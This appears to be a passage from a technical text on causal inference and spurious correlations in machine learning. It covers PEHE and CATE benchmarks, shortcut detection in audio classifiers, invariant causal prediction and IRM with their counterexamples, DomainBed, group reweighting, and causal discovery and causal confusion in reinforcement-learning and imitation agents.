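Many users of causal inference want the size of one effect rather than a whole graph. In the earlier variant of the hospital where the drug adds 5 points for severely ill patients and 15 for mildly ill ones, the true average effect is 10 points, because the two groups are equally large. Two common scores for an estimate are:

error in the average effect = | average estimated effect − average true effect |

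PEHE = √( average of (estimated effect − true effect)² )

Precision in estimation of heterogeneous effects (PEHE) is the root mean squared difference between each individual's estimated and true effects, so a lower value is better. Some papers leave out the square root.

| Estimated effect, severe / mild | Error in the average | PEHE | Who seems to benefit more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 10 | 0 | 5 | Neither group |
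| 15 / 5 | 0 | 10 | Severe (wrong) |
| 11 / 21 | 6 | 6 | Mild (right) |

The top two estimates have the same error in the average effect, although one of them would direct a scarce drug to the wrong patients. PEHE separates them, but it ranks the estimate of 10 points for everyone above the only one that identifies who benefits more. A hospital with too little of the drug would do best with the estimate that identifies who benefits more, even though it has the largest error in the average effect.

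PEHE is also difficult to use in practice because it requires each patient's outcome both with and without treatment, and nobody can observe both. A randomised trial can estimate the average effect well, but not each patient's effect. Benchmark designers therefore usually take real patient records and generate the outcomes from their own equations, so those equations influence which method scores best.

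In *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (2021), Curth and colleagues argued that the designs of two popular benchmarks of this kind, IHDP and ACIC2016, each favour some algorithms over others, and that papers reporting results on them rarely acknowledge this. IHDP uses records from a trial of support for premature infants. In a widely used version, the expected outcome is an exponential function of the child's characteristics if the child is untreated and a linear function if the child is treated.

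A simplified version with one characteristic x shows how this can affect the ranking. If the outcome is eˣ without treatment and x + 4 with it, the effect is x + 4 − eˣ, which is no simpler than the outcomes, so a method that fits separate models to treated and untreated patients suits this design. If the outcome with treatment were eˣ + 4, the effect would be 4 for everybody, and a method that assumes simple effects would have the advantage.

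Any equations used to simulate outcomes favour some methods over others, so replacing IHDP with another single benchmark would only change which methods score well. A benchmark designer can instead vary the complexity of the outcomes and of the treatment effect separately, and report where each method does well. Readers would still need to judge which of those conditions resembles their own patients' data.

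### Scoring shortcut detectors

A shortcut detector tries to identify the spurious features that a trained model uses. A planted correlation can be used to score the detector only if the model learned it. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers* (September 2026), Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes therefore checked which planted correlations their networks had learned before scoring the detector.

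Researchers paired each of five target sounds with a companion sound that often occurs with it in real recordings. For each pair, they trained one network on target clips that contained the companion and another on target clips without it. They counted a shortcut as learned if the network trained with the companion did significantly better on test clips that contained it. They measured accuracy as the average of the share of target clips the network recognised and the share of other clips it correctly rejected.

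| Target and companion | Companion present | Companion absent | Relevant concept from the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | Laughter |
| Bird and wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | Continuous sound |
| Car and male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | Male speech |
| Liquid and female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | Speaking |
| Dog and clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | None |

Only the target clips differed between the two tests, so they account for the whole change. Because they make up half of the average, the share of liquid sounds the network recognised fell by about 54 points when the speech was absent.

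The detector hides short stretches of each clip to find the moments that most affect the network's output. Six audio-language models then describe those moments, and a text model condenses the descriptions into a few concepts for each class. The detector keeps a concept only if at least three of the six models produced it.

By this method, the detector named three of the four learned shortcuts. For birds it reported only a "continuous sound", which Bolaños and colleagues count as a failure in their strict score, though they note that a person could identify the wind by listening to the clips. The detector was right to report nothing about clocks, because the dog network had not learned that shortcut. Scoring it against all five planted correlations would have counted this as a failure and given it three out of five.

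Four learned shortcuts are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. With three of the four detected, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. Bolaños and colleagues also report no false alarms in six networks (the five trained without companions and the dog network), which is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 46%.

The test for whether a network learned a shortcut is imperfect too, because the clips with and without a companion are different recordings. Even the bird network trained without wind scored 8 points higher on the windy clips, so those clips may have been easier. That could explain nearly half of the 18-point drop for birds. For cars and liquids, the networks trained without the companion did about equally well on both sets of clips, so the evidence for those shortcuts is stronger.

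The scoring rule also doesn't penalize unexpected concepts. A network trained without companions passes if the detector's output includes the target sound. For the applause network trained without laughter, the output also included "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". Bolaños and colleagues found crowd-related labels on 21 of the 30 applause clips they examined, so crowd noise might be a real shortcut that they had not planted. They attribute "explosion" to the audio-language models misidentifying the applause. Testing the network on applause without a crowd would help show whether it relies on crowd noise.

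Requiring agreement between models can also make the detector reject a correct answer. One of the six models, Audio Flamingo Next, named the wind, and by itself it would have identified all four learned shortcuts. The detector rejected its answer because too few of the other models agreed. A user who didn't know the planted sounds could not have told which model to trust.

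## Tests of methods that compare environments

Some methods keep training data from different environments separate and look for a rule that works in all of them, whereas pooled training ignores where each example came from.

Methods that compare environments rely on the fact that a rule that predicts the target from its direct causes stays optimal under any intervention that leaves the target's own equation unchanged. In the invented hospital, for example, replacing the doctors' judgement with a coin flip changed the overall recovery rate of treated patients, but the rate among severely ill patients who took the drug stayed at 50%.

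Methods that compare environments search for a rule that holds across all of them and treat it as causal. This works only if the environments differ enough to reveal which rules are unstable.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed a method for data in which each candidate cause is a separate variable. It works as follows:

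1. For every possible set of inputs, fit a regression of the target in each environment.
2. Reject the set if the relationship, or the distribution of the errors left over, differs between environments.
3. Report as causes only the inputs that appear in every surviving set.

Suppose X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. In both environments, Y equals X₁ plus noise with a variance of 10. The second environment raises the variance of X₁ from 10 to 20 and the variance of the noise in X₂ from 1 to 10.

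| Inputs used | Variance left over, first environment | Variance left over, second environment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 | Reject |
| X₁ | 10 | 10 | Keep |
| X₂ | 0.95 | 7.5 | Reject |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.91 | 5 | Reject |

The two sets that contain X₂ predict best, but only X₁ by itself gives errors with the same distribution in both environments. If its assumptions hold, the method accepts the true set of causes with high probability, and Peters and colleagues use this to derive confidence intervals for the causal effects.

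This protects against naming false causes, but the method can still miss true ones. If the second environment had changed only the noise in X₂, the variance of Y would be 20 in both environments, so the set with no inputs would also survive. No input would then appear in every surviving set, and the method would report no causes.

Arjovsky and colleagues identify three further limits. The method needs the noise in the target to stay the same across environments. In their example, that noise has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so even the correct set of inputs fails the test. The number of possible sets also doubles with each extra input, so 20 inputs give more than a million sets. The method also assumes that the inputs are meaningful causal variables, which the pixels of a photograph are not.

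### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019 to avoid these limits. It splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Training then solves a constrained problem:

minimise Σ errorₑ(w ∘ Φ) over all training environments e

subject to: w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every environment e

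In the cow and camel example, Φ might keep the animal's outline and discard the background. If Φ kept only the background, the best classifier would be more confident that an animal on grass is a cow in a country where 90% of cows stand on grass than in one where 80% do. No single w could then satisfy the constraint.

The constraint is expensive to check because each candidate Φ requires a separate optimisation in every environment. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty. It treats the whole network as Φ, fixes w at the number 1, and measures whether multiplying the network's output by a slightly different number would lower the error in each environment:

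minimise Σ [errorₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of errorₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)²]

If the slope is zero in an environment, slightly rescaling the output does not reduce the error there. The parameter λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to prediction error.

The earlier example from Arjovsky and colleagues, with noise variances σ² of 10 and 20, shows how the penalty works:

| Rule | Error, σ² = 10 | Error, σ² = 20 | Slope, σ² = 10 | Slope, σ² = 20 |
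|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled: 0.06 × X₁ + 0.94 × X₂ | 0.92 | 0.96 | +0.59 | −0.59 |
| X₁ alone | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Always predict 0 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The pooled rule's predictions are slightly too large in the first environment and slightly too small in the second. The two slopes cancel in the pooled data, but the penalty squares each one separately. The total loss is 1.87 + 0.69λ for the pooled rule and 30 for the causal rule, which uses X₁ alone, so the causal rule has the lower loss once λ exceeds about 41.

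For a rule with weights a on X₁ and b on X₂, the slope is zero when

σ² × (a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0

The condition can hold for two different values of σ² only if the bracket and b² are both zero. Then b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1. Two environments therefore rule out everything except the causal rule and the rule that always predicts 0, and the causal rule has the lower error.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a more general guarantee for linear models. The inputs can be an unknown linear mixture of causal and spurious features, and the data don't have to be Gaussian. If a representation gives an invariant predictor in the training environments, the predictor will also be invariant in every other environment that the assumptions allow. The number of training environments must exceed

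d − r + d/r

where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent features that the representation keeps. The environments must also differ from one another in enough directions. With 1,000 inputs, a representation that keeps 500 features needs more than 502 environments, and one that keeps a single feature needs more than 1,999.

The requirement is often stricter than necessary. The example with X₁ and X₂ would need more than three environments to meet it, but two are enough. Arjovsky and colleagues often found two environments sufficient in their experiments, but could not prove a similar guarantee for non-linear networks.

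### The 2019 linear experiment

To test IRMv1 against known causal weights, Arjovsky and colleagues expanded the example to ten causes and ten effects of the target. They built eight versions by combining three choices:

- The model receives the inputs directly, or after a rotation that mixes them.
- A hidden confounder influences the causes, the target and the effects, or there is no such confounder.
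- The noise that varies between environments is in the target, or in its effects.

Each version used 1,000 samples from three training environments. The experiments compared IRMv1 with pooled training and invariant causal prediction, and measured the errors in the causal and non-causal weights separately.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" reports that IRMv1 estimated both the causal and non-causal weights most accurately across the eight versions of the experiment. In most cases its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than those of pooled training. Invariant causal prediction made small errors on the non-causal weights but large ones on the causal weights, because it rejected most inputs as causes.

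IRMv1 succeeded here with only three environments, although the guarantee requires more than 12 for a representation that keeps the ten causal features out of 20 inputs. However, the comparison put invariant causal prediction at a disadvantage, because half of the versions violated its assumption that the noise in the target stays the same across environments.

### A stable combination of unstable features

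Unstable features can combine into one that looks stable when there are too few environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analysed this problem for classifiers. In its model, some features have the same relationship with the label in every environment, while the averages of others depend on the environment.

Suppose a classifier receives two measurements of a photograph's background, greenness and brightness, each with a noise variance of 1. Pictures of cows have the averages below, and pictures of camels have the same averages with the signs reversed.

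| Country | Greenness | Brightness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training country | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Second training country | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Test country | −3 | −1 | −4 |

Neither measurement is stable, but their sum averages 4 for cows and −4 for camels in both training countries. The best classifier based on the sum is the same in both, so the sum satisfies IRM's constraint. This classifier is wrong about 0.2% of the time. If the animal's shape gives a score that averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels, with the same noise, a classifier that uses shape alone is wrong 16% of the time. Minimising the training error under the constraint therefore favours the background. In the test country, the classifier based on the sum is wrong for 99.8% of pictures.

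A third training country where cows averaged 2 for greenness and 4 for brightness would expose the problem, because no weighting of the two measurements would then be stable. More generally, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that for linear models with unlimited data, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more environments than unstable features, and otherwise relies on unstable features. A photograph can have thousands of such features, but a developer may have pictures from only a few places.

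For non-linear models, a predictor can behave almost exactly like the best invariant predictor on the training data, and so come very close to the lowest IRMv1 loss, but behave like a model trained on the pooled data in environments far from the training data. If the link between the unstable features and the label reverses in those environments, the predictor's accuracy falls almost to zero.

The proof shows that a bad solution exists, but not that gradient descent will find it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that the proof also relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the predictor in effect memorise each one. Even so, the proof undermines the main reason for using IRM, which was to get reliable predictions in unfamiliar conditions.

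### A counterexample with two bits

More environments do not always help. Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs and a label, Y, each equal to +1 or −1. The two label values are equally likely. The first input, X₁, represents the digit and differs from the label in 10% of examples in every environment. The second, X₂, represents the colour and differs from the label in 20% of examples in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

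A model for this problem has only four outputs, one for each combination of inputs. By symmetry, reversing both inputs reverses the sign of the output, so two numbers determine all four. These are a, the output when both inputs are +1, and b, the output when X₁ is +1 and X₂ is −1.

With squared error, IRMv1's slope is zero in an environment when the average of Φ × (Φ − Y) is zero. If colour disagrees with the label in a proportion β of examples, this condition becomes

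a² × (0.9 − 0.8β) + b² × (0.1 + 0.8β) = a × (0.9 − β) + b × (β − 0.1)

Both sides are straight lines in β, so a rule that satisfies the condition for two values of β satisfies it for all of them. Four rules do:

| a | b | What the rule uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Nothing (it always predicts 0) |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | The digit |
| 0.96 | 0.29 | The digit and the colour |
| 0.29 | 0.96 | The digit and the opposite of the colour |

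Only the first two are invariant in the sense of the original constraint. With a very large λ, IRMv1 chooses the third, because it has the lowest training error of the four. Kamath and colleagues give these losses, which are half the average squared error:

| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM (digit only) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
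| IRMv1 with a very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Checking a single multiplier w is not enough to detect every unstable rule. When the third rule's output is 0.29, the average label is 0.38 in the first training environment and 0.50 in the second. A classifier that could adjust each output separately would therefore need different values in the two environments, so full IRM would reject the rule. But a single multiplier rescales all the outputs together, which lets the errors at 0.29 and 0.96 cancel. Adding training environments does not fix this if colour disagrees with the label in less than 28% of examples in each one.

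The damage is to the model's confidence rather than its answers. Every rule in the table of losses, except the one that always predicts 0, gives the answer that the digit indicates, so each is right 90% of the time, even on the test data.

Kamath and colleagues then trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST with the same flip rates. IRMv1 had about the same test loss as pooled training, although the calculation predicts a higher one. It did worse relative to pooled training when the network processed the digit and the colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit problem.

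They also show that full IRM can select a poor predictor. In another example, two inputs each give an invariant predictor. The first always has a loss of 0.47, while the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ depends on the environment. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second predictor, which has the higher loss wherever θ is positive.

### Six linear unit tests

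Aubin and colleagues built a set of small problems to test which failures occur in practice. Example 1 is a regression problem whose inputs include both causes and effects of the target. Example 2 imitates the problem of telling cows from camels. Example 3 has a stable feature that separates two classes by a narrow margin and unstable features that separate them by a wide one. Each example also has a scrambled version, in which a rotation mixes the inputs, making six problems in all.

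The standard version has five causal or stable inputs, five spurious ones, and three environments with 10,000 training examples each. For each method, Aubin and colleagues tried 20 random choices of hyperparameters, which are settings, such as λ, that training does not adjust. They kept the choice with the lowest error on validation data from the same environments as the training data. They repeated the whole process, including generating the data, 50 times.

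The tests covered pooled training, IRMv1 and two methods that compare gradients. AND-mask updates a weight only when the gradients from most environments would change it in the same direction, and inter-environmental gradient alignment (IGA) penalises differences between the environments' gradients. The table gives squared error for Example 1 and the share of wrong answers for the other two examples.

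| Method | Example 1, first environment | Example 2, second environment | Example 3, first environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 1.62 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| IRMv1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| AND-mask | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| IGA | 4.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Oracle | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRMv1 for problems like Example 1, where it removed about 90% of the gap between pooled training and the oracle in the first environment and 69% in the third. In Example 3, with three environments, IRMv1 did no better than pooled training. It came close to the oracle with about six environments, one more than the number of spurious inputs, which matches the threshold Rosenfeld and colleagues derived.

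Example 2 is harder for a different reason. The animal determines the label almost perfectly, but its inputs are 100 times smaller than those for the background, so the model needs very large weights to use them. Gradient descent takes a long time to reach such weights, and most forms of regularisation discourage them. The background matches the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of examples in the three environments, so a model that uses only the background already has little training error.

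IRMv1's error rates match those of a model that labels every animal on grass a cow and every animal on sand a camel. In the first environment, 30% of the animals are cows and 32% of the backgrounds are grass, so this model is wrong 43% of the time when the backgrounds are shuffled in the test data. The same calculation gives 50% and 42% for the other two environments, and IRMv1's measured error rates are 43%, 50% and 42%.

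The penalty is too weak to prevent this unless λ is large. With the logistic loss, a rule that treats the background as 97% reliable everywhere has a total loss of about 0.40 across the three environments, and its squared slopes add up to only about 0.01. Choosing λ on the validation data doesn't help, because the background is as reliable there as in the training data. A value of λ that pushed the model away from the background without teaching it to use the animal would do worse in validation.

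Invariant-feature subspace recovery, a later method, comes close to the oracle on Example 2 by comparing averages instead of losses across environments. Among cows, each background input averages 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98 in the three environments, while each animal input averages 0.01 in all of them. The averages therefore change only in the spurious direction, and removing that direction from the data leaves the animal inputs as the only useful ones for a classifier. The method would miss a background that matched the animal equally often in all three environments, because the averages would not change.

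### DomainBed and the choice of hyperparameters

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether any of these methods improved on a well-tuned pooled model when used with larger networks. Its testbed, DomainBed, compared nine training methods, including pooled training and IRM, on seven image datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one environment at a time, tried 20 sets of hyperparameters for each method and repeated the study three times, which required training 45,900 networks.

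They concluded that pooled training matched the best methods when it had a modern network and data augmentation, which means randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring the training pictures. It also had higher average accuracy than the best published results on four datasets:

| Dataset | Best published result | Tuned pooled training |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
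| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.5% |

These differences do not isolate the effect of the training method, because most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used ResNet-18, while DomainBed used the larger ResNet-50. The comparison within DomainBed is fairer because all nine methods had the same networks and the same number of trials.

DomainBed is also a weak test of how methods handle planted correlations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes how the pictures look but probably not how a picture relates to its label. In PACS, for instance, a dog is labeled a dog whether it appears in a photograph or a sketch. A method designed to discard clues whose link to the label varies between environments has little to gain on a dataset without such clues.

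The study had a more lasting effect on how researchers choose hyperparameters. A developer cannot know the conditions in which a model will be used, so any choice of validation data assumes something about them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three options. Applied to two simple rules for the original Colored MNIST, these options would lead to different choices:

| Data used for selection | Colour rule | Digit rule | Rule selected |
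|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from both training environments | 85% | 75% | Colour |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 85% | 75% | Colour |
| Images from the test environment | 10% | 75% | Digit |

Holding out a whole environment doesn't help here because colour agrees with the label in most images from both training environments. The correlation reverses only in the test environment, and selecting a model on that environment uses information the benchmark is meant to withhold. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept this as a valid way to benchmark methods, but they allow it for research if researchers disclose it and limit how often they consult the test data. They also argue that a method with no selection procedure is incomplete.

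This affects the best-known result for IRM, the 2019 experiment on Colored MNIST. According to Kamath and colleagues, IRMv1's hyperparameters were chosen to maximize the lowest accuracy across the training and test environments, while those for pooled training were chosen arbitrarily. IRMv1's 66.9% test accuracy therefore shows what the method can reach with good settings, not what a developer without test data would get. When Kamath and colleagues gave both methods random hyperparameters, IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss. But the IRMv1 network that scored best on its training objective did worse at test than always predicting 0.

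### Group reweighting and last-layer retraining

Another approach uses groups instead of environments, with one group for each combination of label and spurious feature. Unlike IRM, it requires someone to identify the spurious feature and annotate it in the data, but it can work when all the data come from one place.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues applied group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) to Waterbirds in 2020. The method gives more weight to groups on which the network has had a high loss. This can fail when a large network memorises the few exceptions, because their training loss then falls to zero. The method therefore needs strong regularisation or early stopping. It can also add a term C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a chosen constant. The term is seven times as large for a group of 8 pictures as for a group of 392.

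Deep feature reweighting (DFR), from 2023, retrains only the network's last layer, using a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. It assumes that a network trained in the ordinary way already detects the causal feature, but that its last layer gives too much weight to the spurious one. Retraining on balanced data should correct this. In the original experiments, a balanced set a quarter the size of the training data gave results similar to group DRO's.

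### A comparison from 2026

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested both methods with much less data. They also tested newer methods that use explanations of the network's decisions, but did not test IRM.

The nine tests used five image datasets, four of them in two versions. Except in the fifth dataset, each test had 800 training and 200 validation images. The spurious feature had the same value in 98% of the images in one or both classes, which left 8 training and 2 validation images in each of the smallest groups. All the correction methods started from the same ResNet-18, trained from random weights on the pooled data.

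Right-reason class artifact compensation (RR-ClArC) finds the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the spurious feature, then penalises the network for responding to it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to alter each picture until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the class really changed. For example, if making a watermark bolder changes the prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling", the teacher keeps the label "not smiling". The altered picture becomes a training example that breaks the correlation.

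The table gives average accuracy over the four groups for five of the nine tests. The methods that need group labels had the correct ones. In the first three tests, both classes had a 98% link to the spurious feature, while in the Camelyon17 test only one class did.

| Task and spurious feature | Uncorrected | Group DRO | DFR | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 51.1% | 61.3% | 52.1% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
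| Smiling; watermark | 51.3% | 56.3% | 57.5% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7% | 73.0% | 73.1% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue (Camelyon17); hospital's colour cast | 75.4% | 81.0% | 81.8% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of an ovarian follicle; its size | 72.5% | 79.2% | 82.7% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Across all nine tests, DFR improved on the uncorrected network by an average of about 4 points, group DRO by 7, RR-ClArC by 14 and CFKD by 19. CFKD came first in six tests and second in two, but it made no difference on the Camelyon17 test in the table.

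CFKD also had information that the other methods lacked, because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data. This network stood in for a human expert who can classify even the rare groups correctly. Bender had led the work that introduced CFKD, so a test by independent researchers would carry more weight.

DFR was at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender gave it no separate data. In eight of the tests, it retrained the last layer on 32 pictures that the network had already seen. In most of these tests, the network already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero and retraining barely changed the weights. The follicle dataset provided 372 balanced pictures, of which the network initially classified 81.6% correctly, and DFR gained 10 points. This suggests that the gains elsewhere were small more because data was scarce than because retraining one layer is a flawed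 idea.

Obtaining group labels is another obstacle. Delzer and Bender tried to estimate them by clustering maps of the image regions that influenced the network's answers. This worked well for the squares but produced no usable labels for the blond-hair task, where the clusters often reflected background colour instead of gender. With the estimated labels, accuracy on follicles fell from 79.2% to 73.5% for group DRO and from 82.7% to 76.1% for DFR. RR-ClArC's accuracy fell to 68.8%, below that of the uncorrected network.

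Choosing hyperparameters remains a problem even when the labels are correct. If a group has only two validation pictures, a single mistake changes that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average over the four groups by 12.5. The 12.5-point change is larger than the average gain from either group DRO or DFR, so chance can decide which settings look best.

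## Experiments with agents that act

Methods that compare environments learn from data that others have collected. An agent, a program that chooses actions, collects much of its own data, and its actions affect what it observes next. Researchers usually study agents in simulated worlds, because whoever writes a world's rules knows every cause in it.

An agent's successive observations depend on one another, so they are not i.i.d. Its habits can also create correlations that the rules of the world do not contain. But unlike a classifier trained on a fixed set of photographs, an agent can test a correlation by acting differently.

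The blicket detector, a device from developmental psychology, is a box that lights up when certain blocks, called blickets, are on top of it. Suppose block A is a blicket and block B is not, but a demonstrator always puts them on together. An agent cannot tell from the demonstrations which block lights the box, but it can find out by putting B on alone. However, an agent that earns a reward whenever the box lights up may copy the demonstrator, since that works every time, and never try B alone.

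### Two counters that rise together

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) designed a small simulated world to mislead neural networks. At each step, the agent chooses an action a from 0 to 3, and five variables change. In the equations below, a prime marks a variable's value at the next step, and N(m, s) is Gaussian noise with mean m and spread s.

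- x₁′ := x₁ + N(1, 1)
- x₂′ := x₁ if a = 0, otherwise x₂, plus N(0, 1)
- x₃′ := x₃ + N(0, 1), plus x₁, x₂, 5 or 10 for a = 0, 1, 2 or 3
- x₄′ := 0.1 × x₃ + 0.9 × x₄ + N(0, 0.5)
- τ′ := τ plus 10, 20, 5 or 5 for a = 0, 1, 2 or 3

Neither x₁ nor τ appears in the other's equation, but both rise over time. If both start at 0 and the agent acts at random, then after n steps x₁ averages n and τ averages 10n. Pooling every step from many episodes of 100 steps gives x₁ a variance of 900, τ a variance of 86,875, and the pair a covariance of 8,500. Their correlation is therefore

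8,500 / √(900 × 86,875) = 0.96

Elapsed time is the confounder. Comparing only records from the same step, such as step 50 of every episode, would give a correlation of zero. Longer episodes make the problem worse, since the pooled correlation is only 0.75 when episodes last 10 steps.

Yu and colleagues remove such false links by testing whether a variable still helps predict another's next value once the action and all the other current variables are known. The current τ and the action determine the next τ exactly, so x₁ adds nothing and the test rejects the link. The researchers prove that this test finds the right links under any policy (any rule for choosing actions), provided that the agent observes all the relevant variables, the next values are independent of one another given the current ones, and no real dependence cancels out by coincidence.

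The links in this world also depend on the action. For example, x₁ affects x₃ only when the agent chooses action 0. Yu and colleagues compared three ways of recovering the links for each action. Two of them use attention, the weights a network gives to its inputs.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention over all variables, with no causal graph | 90.0% |
| Separate causal discovery for each action | 97.0% |
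| One causal graph for all actions, then attention | 99.3% |

The methods differ more than these scores suggest. With five current variables, five next values and four actions, there are 100 possible links, of which 26 are real. If the score gives every possible link equal weight, an algorithm that reported no links would get 74%. Attention alone would then make about ten mistakes, and the combined method fewer than one on average.

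The same weakness appeared in a task from the strategy game StarCraft II, in which the agent had to produce as many soldiers as possible. Without a causal graph, the network gave the game clock a weight of about 0.78 when predicting the number of supply depots after an order to build one. The agent built more depots as the game went on, so the clock predicted their number well but did not cause it to increase. The discovered causal graph removed this link.

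An agent's behaviour can also hide real causes. In StarCraft II, more workers bring in more money, but the causal graph had no link from workers to money. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent rarely trying to build more workers, which left too little variation in the data to reveal the link.

### Breaking a false link between keys and health

In *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) rewarded an agent for finding the missing evidence. The agent moves around a grid and loses health at every step. Food restores its health, and the episode ends if its health reaches zero. The agent earns a reward for opening chests with keys, but not for pressing a button that switches a lamp on and off.

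| Layout | Arrangement | False link from keys to health |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 5 grid, items placed at random | No |
| B | Fixed map where the agent must collect the key before the food | Yes |
| C | 10 × 10 grid, items placed at random but with food near the key and the chest far away | Yes |

In layouts B and C the agent usually holds a key when it eats, so holding a key predicts a rise in health. Layout C shows that changing the map in every episode does not help if the food stays beside the key.

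The causal model in these experiments is a linear regression that predicts each feature from the features one step earlier. It penalises extra links and keeps only the large weights as arrows. Volodin and colleagues chose the features by hand and made the food signal unreliable, so that the agent sometimes saw food where there was none. This made the regression more likely to rely on the key.

A simplified case from the paper, recast in terms of food and keys, shows how the agent's behaviour determines the result. Suppose a sensor misses the food at a proportion p of meals, and the agent has no key at a proportion q of meals. When the regression predicts the rise in health, the weight it gives the sensor is

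q / (p + q − pq)

With p = 10%, the weights are as follows.

| Meals eaten without a key | Weight on the food sensor | Weight on the key |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.11 |

If eating without a key takes ten particular moves in a row, an agent choosing at random between two moves will succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. This is the case in the top row, where the model relies almost entirely on the key. Longer random exploration would add meals with and without a key in the same proportion and leave the weights unchanged.

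Volodin and colleagues therefore define the correct graph as the one with the smallest worst-case error across policies. In the simplified case, a model that uses the sensor has an error of at most 0.1, while a model that uses the key has an error of 1 when the agent always eats without a key.

To look for such a policy, they fit a graph to data from random behaviour, train the agent on a reward intended to expose mistakes in the graph, and refit the graph with the new data. They tried three rewards:

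- The edge reward targets one arrow. For keys→health, it pays the agent for having many keys and low health at the same time.
- The node reward pays for bringing one variable to a chosen value, such as zero keys, while keeping the rest of the agent's behaviour similar.
- The loss reward pays the agent whenever the causal model predicts badly.

An agent can break the false link between holding a key and regaining health by using the key on a chest and then eating. The key disappears when the chest opens, but the food still restores health.

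With either random behaviour or training on the ordinary reward, the algorithm found the true graph in layout A but almost never in B or C. It succeeded more often with the intervention rewards. On layout B, the median number of episodes needed with the edge and loss rewards fell as the number of interventions rose. The loss reward did best on B because the other two work only after the algorithm picks the right arrow or variable to test. Volodin and colleagues ran each setting ten times, so the direction of these differences is more reliable than their size.

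An agent receives the loss reward for any prediction error, including error from pure noise. In a noisier world, it could therefore earn the reward by seeking out unpredictable places that contain no evidence about causes.

Intervention also can't produce a single correct graph if the model lacks a relevant variable. Suppose an agent turns left or right at a fork and enters one of two identical-looking corridors, with food at the end of the left one and a key at the end of the right one. A model that sees only the corridor should give food the same probability as a left turn, so its best prediction changes with the agent's policy, however much data it has.

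### Why more input can make an imitator worse

Many agents learn from recordings of an expert instead of exploring for themselves. In behaviour cloning, the simplest such method, a network learns to predict the expert's action from what the expert saw. Training is ordinary supervised learning, but once the network takes control, its own actions affect the inputs it receives.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the danger with a car that has a brake indicator on its dashboard. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, although braking causes the light. With the dashboard covered, the network has to use the road and drives better. Causal confusion is the name for this reliance on a correlate of the right decision in place of its cause.

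Accuracy on the recordings does little to reveal this problem. Suppose a camera takes 20 frames a second, and the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds. The brake indicator in the previous frame matches the current action in all but 2 of each minute's 1,200 frames, the ones where braking starts and stops. A rule that copies the indicator is therefore right 99.8% of the time, and it is equally accurate on new recordings of the same driver. But a car that follows this rule never starts to brake, because the indicator stays off until the car brakes.

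To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs in two control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. Networks with this extra input needed far more demonstrations to match networks without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the expert's actions better on held-out recordings but scored fewer points when it played.

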